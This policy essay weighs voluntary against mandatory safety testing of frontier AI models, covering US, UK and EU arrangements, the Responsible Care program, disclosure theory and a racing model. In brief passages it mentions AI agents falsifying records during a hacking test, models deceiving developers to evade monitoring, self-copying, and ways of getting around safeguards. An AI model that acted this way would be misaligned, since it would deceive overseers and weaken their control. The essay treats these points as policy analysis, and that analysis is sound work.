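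The threat needed to be larger than the shutdown alone would suggest. OpenAI's restricted launch lasted 12 days. If the company thought that refusing would risk a 19-day shutdown like Anthropic's, and counted only lost days, it would agree only if it put the chance of a shutdown above 12/19, or about 63%. A real company would also worry that the next shutdown might last much longer, and that customers would leave a supplier whose service could stop without warning. This kind of uncertainty makes a threat stronger but less useful for safety, because developers can't tell what to fix if they don't know what provokes the government.

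The episode bears on the second premise because the government stopped a model without its developer's consent. But this was easy because Anthropic is an American company, officials know it well, and it runs its models on computers it controls. The same action against an open-weight model would leave every downloaded copy working. It would have little effect on a Chinese company that trains and releases its models at home, and officials can't apply it to a project they haven't heard of.

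Export controls limit who may receive a product. They also don't make anyone submit to a test, and the June order depends on developers handing over models that officials want to study. De Mooy explains that an executive order can't create new duties or penalties unless it enforces powers that Congress has already granted. To compel access, the administration would have to use a statute such as the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

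The harshest measure of the summer fell on Anthropic, which had been giving models to government testers since 2024. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system" and suggests that the measure had more to do with the administration's feud with Anthropic than with safety. The motive is hard to establish from outside, and Conner allows that the action may have been legitimate. Either way, other developers could conclude that showing officials a powerful model gives them a reason to restrict it. If cautious companies stayed away as a result, the threat of restriction would add to adverse selection, the tendency of voluntary schemes to attract those who least need them.

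Anthropic itself argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, though by a different process. Conner wants Congress to grant a temporary power of this kind, with public disclosure and court review. Companies would then face a legal duty instead of an unpredictable threat, which might suit them as well as the public.

### The models Britain did not get

UK AISI also tests by agreement, and it has usually had access to new models before their public release. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to Politico's reporting, summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), the White House had asked both companies to keep these models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises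 the president on computer security. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to UK AISI.

The account relies on unnamed sources, and neither company had answered Kelly's questions when the article appeared. But a senior US official defended the practice to Politico instead of denying it. The official said that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

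If the policy concerns only who tests first, Britain may lose a few weeks and still get access. But most of the value of testing before release lies in those weeks. Once a model is on sale, UK AISI can test what any customer can buy, but it can't warn the developer about a fault before the public encounters it. Conner lists the sharing of models with foreign governments among the matters the unpublished American framework leaves unclear.

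Nothing in these reports suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic had become hostile to British testing. The US government asked these willing developers to wait, and they could agree without breaking any British rule. So a British voluntary regime depends on the company's consent and, in practice, on Washington's. A company's record of cooperation is little help in predicting whether Washington will consent. For a country that hosts few frontier developers, this dependence on Washington may be a bigger weakness than the chance that a developer itself decides to refuse.

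### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page long. Trump and leaders of the six companies signed it on 29 September (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Associated Press).

The companies promised to set up "robust internal controls", have an independent auditor check whether the controls work, and form a board committee to read the auditors' reports. They also promised to try to stop their systems from hacking other people's computers, according to the text quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). None of these promises requires a company to show a model to the government. Each company hires its own auditor, which has some reason to be lenient if it wants to keep the client.

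Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, proposed the accord and circulated the draft, according to Semafor and Politico reporting summarised in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The accord set no timetable and no penalties for companies that broke it.

Stan also reports that Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, though Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the lunch where the others agreed the text. The other evidence supports this, since neither company appears in the Associated Press list or in Basu's, and neither was among the six that accepted deadlines in December. None of these accounts gives a reason. Microsoft had not refused all oversight, since it had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, which is arguably the more demanding commitment. Nvidia, which did sign, was not one of the five companies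 with testing agreements at that point. Companies' willingness to cooperate seems to vary by scheme, so a single list of cooperative companies would be misleading.

The accord soon gained a task force. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported on 4 October that Trump had announced the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The task force then told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The accord contains no penalty to back up this warning.

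*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the six companies accepted in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The pledges are still voluntary, and they set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

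Some of these promises are easy to check, such as naming an auditor by December 31. But a company could meet every deadline and change very little. Outsiders will find it much harder to judge whether its minimum standards are any good, particularly if the company writes them itself and the auditor's report goes only to the board.

### Whether companies kept their earlier promises

The 2023 commitments give some idea of what to expect. A year after the companies made them, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reviewed the results, relying largely on Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed companies' safety efforts for the project AI Lab Watch. The review compared the wording of particular promises with what each company did in public. It describes cases but gives no score, so it can't show what percentage of their promises the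 companies kept.

Stein-Perlman found that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. The companies had promised to reward outsiders for reporting flaws. OpenAI's reward programme excluded problems with its models, though the commitment covered them. Google, Microsoft and Meta ran programmes that met the wording but excluded important safety problems, such as tricks that get around a model's safeguards. Microsoft and Meta also didn't appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the commitments specifically mentioned. Meta replied that it tested whether its models could carry out cyberattacks independently, which might be an early sign of self-copying.

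The number of kept promises depends on whether we count programmes that meet a commitment's wording but not its purpose. If we do, Google, Microsoft and Meta all kept the commitment on rewards; if we don't, none of them did. Companies that helped settle on vague wording can then comply with it with little effort.

Outsiders could not check some promises. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital rights group, complained that companies claimed to have tested their models thoroughly without disclosing the results or even what they had tested for. An OpenAI whistleblower told the Washington Post that the company had squeezed its internal tests of GPT-4o into one week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release.

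All this evidence is from 2024, and testing has become more serious since. Without a comparison group, we also can't tell whether the same companies would have done less if they had promised nothing. The reward programmes did exist, and even a narrow one finds some flaws. But the evidence does suggest where a voluntary promise is likely to fail. The companies kept the easy parts of the White House commitments and interpreted the rest loosely, without withdrawing from the commitments or denouncing them, and few people outside could tell how much was missing.

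### What voluntary testing is good for

Defenders of voluntary testing can concede that it binds no one and still argue that it is useful. Several people told Transformer in 2024 that commitments were a good first step because officials could arrange them faster than legislation and change them more easily. The June order is evidence of that speed, since officials had a framework two months after Trump signed it. A bill can wait longer than that for a hearing, and by then developers may have released another generation of models. Acting quickly is still useful if the result is secret, though less so.

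Trust between engineers may matter more. Evaluators need the developer's help to get a model without its safeguards, run it properly and understand odd results. A company under a court order could hand over exactly what the order specified and answer no questions, while a friendly company can mention that its model recently behaved strangely. Laws can't easily require such candour, but a company may feel freer to offer it if it knows it can withdraw from voluntary testing at any time.

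Voluntary testing also gives the state information it would otherwise lack, including some about models the public has never used. The British tests of Mythos 5 were embarrassing for everyone, but they exposed behaviour that the developer's own safeguards might have hidden. A government that waited for a perfect statute would have known less about the models of 2026. It would also have had fewer officials who understood them, which matters if Congress later asks someone to write binding rules.

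Voluntary arrangements can serve as a draft of those rules. Just Security calls the June order scaffolding for a workable regime, and the signatories of the September accord agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Others value self-regulation itself. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls another voluntary White House document "in many ways a positive step" towards an industry standard.

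The Next Web offers a less charitable reading, that companies cooperate so Congress will leave them alone. A company might sincerely want its models tested and also hope that signing will delay a law it dislikes. Chris Painter of METR told Transformer in 2024 that "eventually we're going to need external assessments with teeth".

CAISI's influence over a reluctant American company comes largely from the company's belief that refusing tests makes regulation more likely. An administration that praises "self-policing" and promises not to burden the industry weakens that belief. The June shutdown strengthened it for a while, at least among companies that sell closed models from American data centres. Neither the administration's stance nor the shutdown gives Z.ai much reason to contact CAISI, and a covert developer has even less.

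## What happens when only some developers are bound

A regime that covers OpenAI but not Z.ai could still make people safer, could achieve almost nothing, or could do harm by sending customers and engineers to the developers it doesn't cover. The outcome depends on three quantities. Set the expected harm from all AI developers without the regime at 1. Let *c* be the share of that harm that comes from covered developers, *e* the fraction of that share that the regime prevents, and *d* the extra harm from displacement, meaning the movement of risky work, customers or talent from regulated developers to unregulated ones. Total expected harm under the regime is then 1 − *ce* + *d*.

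Suppose, using invented numbers, that the regime prevents half the harm from the developers it covers (*e* = 0.5). If those developers account for 90% of the harm, total risk falls from 1 to 0.55 before displacement, and displacement would have to add 0.45 to cancel the benefit. If they account for only 30%, total risk falls to 0.85, and displacement above 0.15 makes the regime worse than none.

Very little is known about the real values. Estimating *c* would require estimating the expected harm from every developer, including those that report nothing, and *c* would differ between accidents at the frontier and criminal misuse of open-weight models. Estimating *e* would require comparing similar models released with and without testing. Researchers could estimate *d* by tracking where customers, staff and computing work go after a rule takes effect. The 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's models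 in June 2026 was an accidental experiment of this kind. Companies that host open-weight models presumably have records of how many new customers arrived in those weeks and how many stayed. But these records would mostly measure the displacement of ordinary business rather than of dangerous work, which is what matters here.

### Who joins a voluntary scheme

The values of *c* and *e* depend partly on who joins. A careful developer can comply with testing with little extra work, because it already employs evaluators and has few faults to repair. A reckless developer would have to change much more. A voluntary scheme may therefore suffer from adverse selection, attracting the developers who least need it. In that case, coverage is low and the members would have caused little harm even without the scheme.

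A bad company may also join a voluntary scheme to look respectable. The classic evidence comes from Responsible Care, which the main American chemical trade association started in 1989. The industry's reputation had collapsed after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required a company to have a programme for reducing waste, for example, but let it choose how much to reduce. Companies graded their own progress, and the association expelled nobody in the first decade.

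In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox used federal pollution records from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level predicted from its size and branch of the industry. In 1990, 130 of the firms were members of the industry's self-regulation program. Large and well-known firms were more likely to join, as one would expect of companies with reputations to protect, but so were firms that polluted more than comparable firms and firms in the dirtier branches of the industry. King and Lenox also call this adverse selection, but they mean that bad firms join to hide their performance, which is the reverse of the pattern people fear in AI testing.

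A scheme that attracts the worst polluters is valuable if it then makes them pollute less, but Responsible Care's members improved no faster than other firms. In the simpler comparisons they improved more slowly, though the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms. Meanwhile, the industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the non-members. If so, *e* was close to zero and *d* was negative, which is almost the reverse of what the founders intended. Members may also have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully.

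Later research found worse results for pollution and much better ones for safety. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and statistically separated the effect of membership from the kind of firm that joins. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants. But Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership made accidents 69% less likely. A second method gave a reduction less than a quarter as large.

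One plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while most of the pollution harms other people. AI developers have similarly mixed incentives. A company that sells access to a closed model has strong reasons to stop thieves from copying the weights, but weaker reasons to spend money preventing a customer from using the model to attack a hospital. A voluntary scheme that spreads good practice should therefore be better at preventing theft than at preventing such attacks.

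### What makes members keep their promises

Independent audits are an obvious remedy, and Responsible Care made them compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) found no significant effect on accidents. These results are discouraging for the White House accord, which relies heavily on auditors. Responsible Care's auditors certified that a company had the right management system, but a company can have one and still pollute. An AI auditor who checks that a safety team exists, without examining the models, could be just as ineffective.

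The power to expel members may matter more. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) describes a comparison of four trade association programmes covering more than 4,000 firms in chemicals, textiles and paper. Dirtier firms tended to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner firms tended to join another. The programmes that had avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members who broke the rules. Lenox presents expulsion as a speculative explanation, and four programmes are too few to establish it.

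An AI company that is expelled from a testing scheme, or resigns, also takes its risk outside the scheme, so *c* falls just as the scheme becomes stricter. The American nuclear industry avoided this because an operator that resigned from its voluntary body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, would still have been subject to a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. According to King and Lenox, the institute twice gave the commission its own assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

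Rules can work even when enforcement is weak. ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management, with outside certification but little power to punish. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with weak swords*, examined more than 3,000 American facilities and found that certified ones cut emissions more than others, even after accounting for past performance and for which facilities chose to join.

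Regulators' attention seems to explain some of the variation. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied facilities subject to the US Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep their promises when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made those promises without being explicitly threatened with sanctions. Facilities with poor records were the least likely to follow through. A government hoping to raise *e* would therefore do better to inspect companies steadily than to make sudden threats like those of June 2026, and it should expect the least improvement from the companies it is most worried about.

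All this research depended on a law that required factories to report their emissions, whether or not they had joined a voluntary program. King and Lenox note that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI is currently one of those industries, because nobody publishes an annual count of each company's dangerous incidents in comparable units.

### When silence counts as bad news

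Economists also have a theory of how a voluntary scheme can end up covering nearly everyone, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each developed in 1981. Suppose every developer can take a free test that accurately scores its model's safety from 0 to 100, that scores are spread evenly across the range, and that customers know this. At first, customers assume that a model without a published score has the average score of 50, so every developer above 50 publishes. The remaining developers average 25, customers lower their guess to 25, and everyone above 25 publishes. This "unravelling" continues until only the very worst developer gains nothing by publishing, and customers can infer its score from the fact that it hasn't published.

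In this theory the government never has to order anyone to take a test, but it does have to make sure customers know who could have taken one. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that some sellers can hide if others have nothing to disclose. Suppose half the developers in the example never had the chance to be tested, and their models are on average as safe as everyone else's. A developer with a bad score can now pretend to be one of them. The process stops at a score of about 41. Developers above it publish, those below it keep quiet, and customers treat every silent developer as a 41, which overrates those hiding bad scores and underrates many of the untested.

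The American testing framework is unpublished, so customers cannot tell whether a developer refused testing or was exempt from it. This gives cover to developers that refuse. A public list of the models that officials have asked to test would help more than another round of pledges.

Unravelling also assumes that people draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in an experiment where some players could reveal or withhold private information. These players revealed good news and withheld bad news, as the theory predicts, but many recipients were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Restaurant customers seem to have made a similar mistake. After Los Angeles County required restaurants to display hygiene grades in the late 1990s, sales became more sensitive to hygiene, which shouldn't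 have happened if diners had already treated a missing grade as a warning. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the field, treats the failure of unravelling as a central problem.

A diner can learn from a few bad meals, but a bank can't learn from repeated experience which of its suppliers' models will cause a catastrophe. Large customers could instead follow a fixed rule, such as refusing to buy any model without a government test report. That would put real pressure on the Texas company in the earlier example, which sells to banks and hospitals. It would do little about an open-weight model that criminals choose because it lacks safeguards, and nothing about a military laboratory that has no customers. Disclosure can raise *c*, but only among developers who need the trust of people who care about safety.

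### The racing model

Displacement can happen even if no customer moves, because a developer outside the regime may change its own behaviour when a rival slows down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the standard model of this. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and each chooses a safety level *z* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *z* and otherwise causes a disaster. Winning depends mostly on capability when µ is large, and mostly on taking fewer precautions when µ is small.

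A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *h*, where *h* measures hostility between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if *h* = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *h* = 1.

Suppose there are *n* teams and nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. The teams all settle on the same safety level *z*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *zh*, so the expected gain is ε*zh*/µ. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has raised the chance of disaster by ε, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, at *z* = µ/(*hn*), or at complete safety if this exceeds 1. The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(*hn*), or zero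 if the teams choose complete safety.

With two teams, µ = 1 and *h* = 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%, and with two teams that are half as hostile it drops to zero. In this example, the chance for two fully hostile teams rises to about 67% if each team knows its own capability, or everyone's, because a team that knows it is weak or sees a rival close behind has more reason to take risks. This conflicts a little with the case for disclosure. Many test reports publish both how safe a model is, which could draw developers into a scheme, and how capable it is, which could make their rivals take more risks.

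Armstrong and colleagues do not work out what happens when a law binds only one team, but their model can be extended to this case. The figures below come from that extension, not from the paper. There are again two fully hostile teams, with µ = 1 and no information about capability, but a law now holds one of them to complete safety. If its rival chooses safety level *z*, the rival wins with probability 1 − *z*²/2. Its expected payoff is *z*(1 − *z*²/2), which is highest when *z* is about 0.82. The rival then wins two-thirds of the time, and the chance of disaster is about 12%, down from 50% without the law.

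The bound team wins one race in three instead of one in two, but its wins are always safe, so its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33. The rival becomes more careful because it already has an advantage, and taking more risks would endanger a victory it will probably get anyway. The result reverses if the rival is reckless and takes no precautions whatever anyone else does. An unbound competitor would then choose a safety level of one-third and win 22% of the time, and the chance of disaster would be 93%. If the law requires that competitor to be completely safe, the competitor never wins and disaster is certain.

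These results fit the earlier sum. Against the careful rival, the covered team starts with half the risk and the law removes all of it. The rival improves too, so *d* is about −0.26 and the world becomes much safer. Against the reckless rival, the covered team starts with only 16% of the risk and *d* is 0.24, so the law makes the world slightly more dangerous.

Much therefore depends on whether the developer outside the rules fears being harmed by a disaster it causes. A government that would suffer from losing control of its own AI system has a reason to be careful, but if it underestimates the danger, it will behave much like a reckless one. A group that expects the damage to fall on its enemies has less reason to hold back. The race model is also much simpler than reality, with a single race for one prize, teams that start out equal, and a law that can impose perfect safety. Real companies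 release AI models every few months, and a company that finishes second can still have a good business.

### "China will not comply"

In American debates the outsider is usually China, and the fear is that domestic rules would let it take the lead. That risk depends on how much a rule delays American companies. A 30-day government review delays a release by about a month, and the company can keep working on its next model while it waits. Published estimates put the best Chinese open-weight models roughly four to ten months behind, depending on the test, so a review of that length could not by itself eliminate the lead. A rule that slowed research could cause a longer delay because the lost time accumulates. If it reduced the pace of progress by 10%, American companies would lose six months over five years. The China argument is therefore weak against testing before release and much stronger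 against limits on training. It applies more directly to proposals like that of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who called in September 2026 for pacing frontier development.

China also regulates AI to some extent. Belfield noted in 2024 that it already had rules for generative AI, that a draft of its AI law used a compute threshold, and that its leadership had committed to setting up an AI safety institute. Beijing might still refuse to admit foreign inspectors, and its rules may not address the dangers Americans worry about. But a Chinese company that does not comply with American law can be subject to Chinese law, and in the racing model the rival's caution matters regardless of who imposes it.

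Elon Musk proposed in September that the biggest American developers and a few Chinese ones test one another's models before release, according to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. Rubio-Licht expects Chinese cooperation to be hard to get. Some American companies might refuse as well, because companies on both sides would have to show unreleased products to their competitors.

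One reply to the China argument is to make domestic rules light enough that they barely slow developers down. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes letting developers opt in to oversight by private bodies that the government would authorise and supervise. In return, developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. This protection would be worth a lot to an American company, but probably little to a Chinese company that publishes its weights and has little to fear from American courts. Another risk is that membership could shield careless developers. King and Lenox argue that Responsible Care gave polluters a kind of insurance, since they could point to their membership after an accident. Ball's scheme would offer such insurance openly, so the scheme's value would depend on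 how strictly the private bodies checked their members. Ball includes safeguards against these bodies competing for members by lowering their standards.

Another reply is to make the rules depend on what other countries do. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries could import the most advanced AI chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation, which would give them a reason to join. A government could also write a condition into its own law, for example by suspending limits on training if foreign models came within three months of the frontier. Someone would have to measure that gap, however, and current estimates range from about four months to ten. Domestic companies that disliked the limits would also have an incentive to argue that their foreign rivals were catching up.

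Supporters of binding the leading developers whatever others do start from the harm those developers could cause themselves. In the terms of the sum, a rule is worth having if *ce* is larger than *d*, whether or not Chinese developers comply. Ball gives part of the reasoning, although he favours an opt-in scheme. New and dangerous abilities are likely to appear first at the frontier, where society is least prepared for them and few companies work. The break-ins of summer 2026 came from models built by such companies. If an American model damages an American hospital, the patients are harmed even if a Chinese model might have done the same six months later.

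This position is persuasive for rules that delay developers only slightly, because they leave little room for displacement. It is weaker for a rule that would delay the leaders for years, since the 16% case in the racing model shows that an outsider's recklessness can outweigh a complete success at home. It also depends on *e* being well above zero, which the history of voluntary schemes gives reason to doubt. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a requirement to fix the faults they find.

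## Mandatory law and the developers it misses

Only a law can require a developer to fix the faults that testers find. Making refusal illegal would matter most for the Texas company in the earlier example, because a regulator could then fine it. Banks and hospitals would also have to think harder about buying from a company that was breaking the law. A reporting law would make it an offence for a company to hide an earlier break-in from testers.

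A law is less effective against a developer that violates it covertly, because it doesn't help officials find where to search. No penalty, however large, affects a developer that the law doesn't cover.

The main Western statutes on frontier models are California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and the European Union's AI Act.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act, most advanced models |
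|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Main targets | Developers with a model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and revenue above $500 million | The same, if the model has a link to New York | Providers on the EU market with a model above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or one the Commission designates |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents | The same, and register with the state | Assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, give officials access on request |
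| Some exclusions | Risks from lawful federal government activity | Governments, academic research at New York universities | Purely military and national-security uses, research before release |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### California and New York

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", those who have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Most of the duties fall on large developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously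 injuring more than 50 people, or to $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's control.

The law sets no standard for how safe a model has to be. Each company writes its own framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Responsible Care gave chemical companies similar freedom, but a large AI developer violates the law if it doesn't follow its own framework.

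SB 53 doesn't require anyone to submit a model for government testing, and it gives no official the power to block a release. The Texas company could comply and still refuse CAISI. It would only have to publish summaries of its own risk assessments and state to what extent outside evaluators took part.

Because of the revenue test, a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no product to sell could train a model above the compute threshold without counting as a large developer. It would still have to report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the law's fines apply only to large developers.

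The reporting duty is also narrower than it looks. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", and three of the four kinds apply only after death, injury or catastrophic harm has happened. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could argue either way about whether this covers OpenAI's agents, which falsified some of their records during a test of hacking skill.

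Legislators weakened the bill before it passed. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and kept assessments of internally used models out of public view. Large developers instead send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. These summaries still give California some information about models the public has never used, which the law's other disclosure rules would not cover.

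New York copied most of California's definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the state's law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The text, published as the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. A large developer must also file a statement naming its owners and contacts before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, which is a very small amount for a company of that size.

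New York will publish a list of the large developers that have filed, and this may be the more useful part of its law. Unlike the unpublished federal framework, a public list lets a rival or a journalist notice a missing name and ask why. The list helps only with developers that somebody already knows about, and it leaves out government laboratories because New York's definition of a "person" covers only nongovernmental ones.

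### The European Union

The AI Act covers more developers, partly because its compute threshold is a tenth of the American ones. GPT-4, for example, is above the European threshold and below the American ones by Belfield's estimate.

The Act also applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, even if they are outside the Union, according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*. It could therefore cover Z.ai, which the American framework leaves out, if Z.ai offers a qualifying model to Europeans. Publishing a model's weights can excuse a provider from some paperwork, but not from the duties for models with "systemic risk", the EU's term for dangers such as large-scale cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. Providers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure the models and the buildings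 that house them.

These duties began in August 2025, but for a year nobody could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents and access to a model, require a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Lawfare) ranks these among the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over frontier AI. An amendment in July delayed separate rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applications, until December 2027 at the earliest, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It did not delay enforcement against providers of the most advanced models.

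Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, refusing to give officials access to a model is an offence in itself, as is supplying misleading information. The Commission can therefore fine a developer that openly refuses access without first showing that its model is dangerous, which would be hard to do without access. However, the powers are only four months old, and the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as the tool of first choice, with formal powers used when those fail.

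The Act leaves out research and development done before a model reaches the market. A provider must notify the European Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, but a developer that never intends to enter the European market doesn't have to. Keeping a model inside the company isn't always enough to avoid the rules. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) treats a model as on the market if its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but models with systemic risk don't qualify for the exemption.

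The other is defence. *Article 2*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever kind of organisation runs them, so a private contractor gets the same exclusion as a ministry. But because of the word "exclusively", a contractor that sold the same system to a hospital would have to follow the rules for that sale. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover. For example, a government might use one system both to look for foreign spies and to watch a protest. But a secret military laboratory, the developer for which the four-premise argument seemed strongest, is clearly outside the Act.

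### The code that Meta refused to sign

The AI Act describes its duties in general terms, so the Commission had independent experts draft a more detailed code of practice. Signing is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, according to Lawfare. Meta refused in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond what the Act required.

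Meta's refusal to sign the code was legal, but it didn't release the company from the Act. Signing gives a company an accepted way to show that it meets its duties, so a company that doesn't sign has to show this some other way and can probably expect more questions. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it decides the size of a fine, which presumably favours companies that made and kept them.

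In June 2026, US officials could only urge Meta to sign a testing agreement, because they had no general power to demand its models. The European Commission can now ask for access to a qualifying Meta model whether or not the company signs the code. A government that backs a voluntary code with a legal duty like this can tolerate some refusals to sign. It can also learn from them, because a company that objects in public has to explain which parts it thinks are unworkable.

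### Where the federal proposals stand

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law requiring frontier developers to submit models for safety review, though several members had tried to write one. On 29 September, the day Trump and the six companies signed their voluntary accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports, citing Warner's office, that Senator Ted Cruz objected. One objection is enough to defeat such a request, so the outcome does not show how a majority would have voted.

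Other senators were drafting a broader bill that would have created a duty of care for AI companies, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. It would also have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November elections. Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, describes a narrower measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure rules for certain AI companies. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan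 moment on Capitol Hill*.

The most sweeping proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which leaked in October, is at the other end of the range. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

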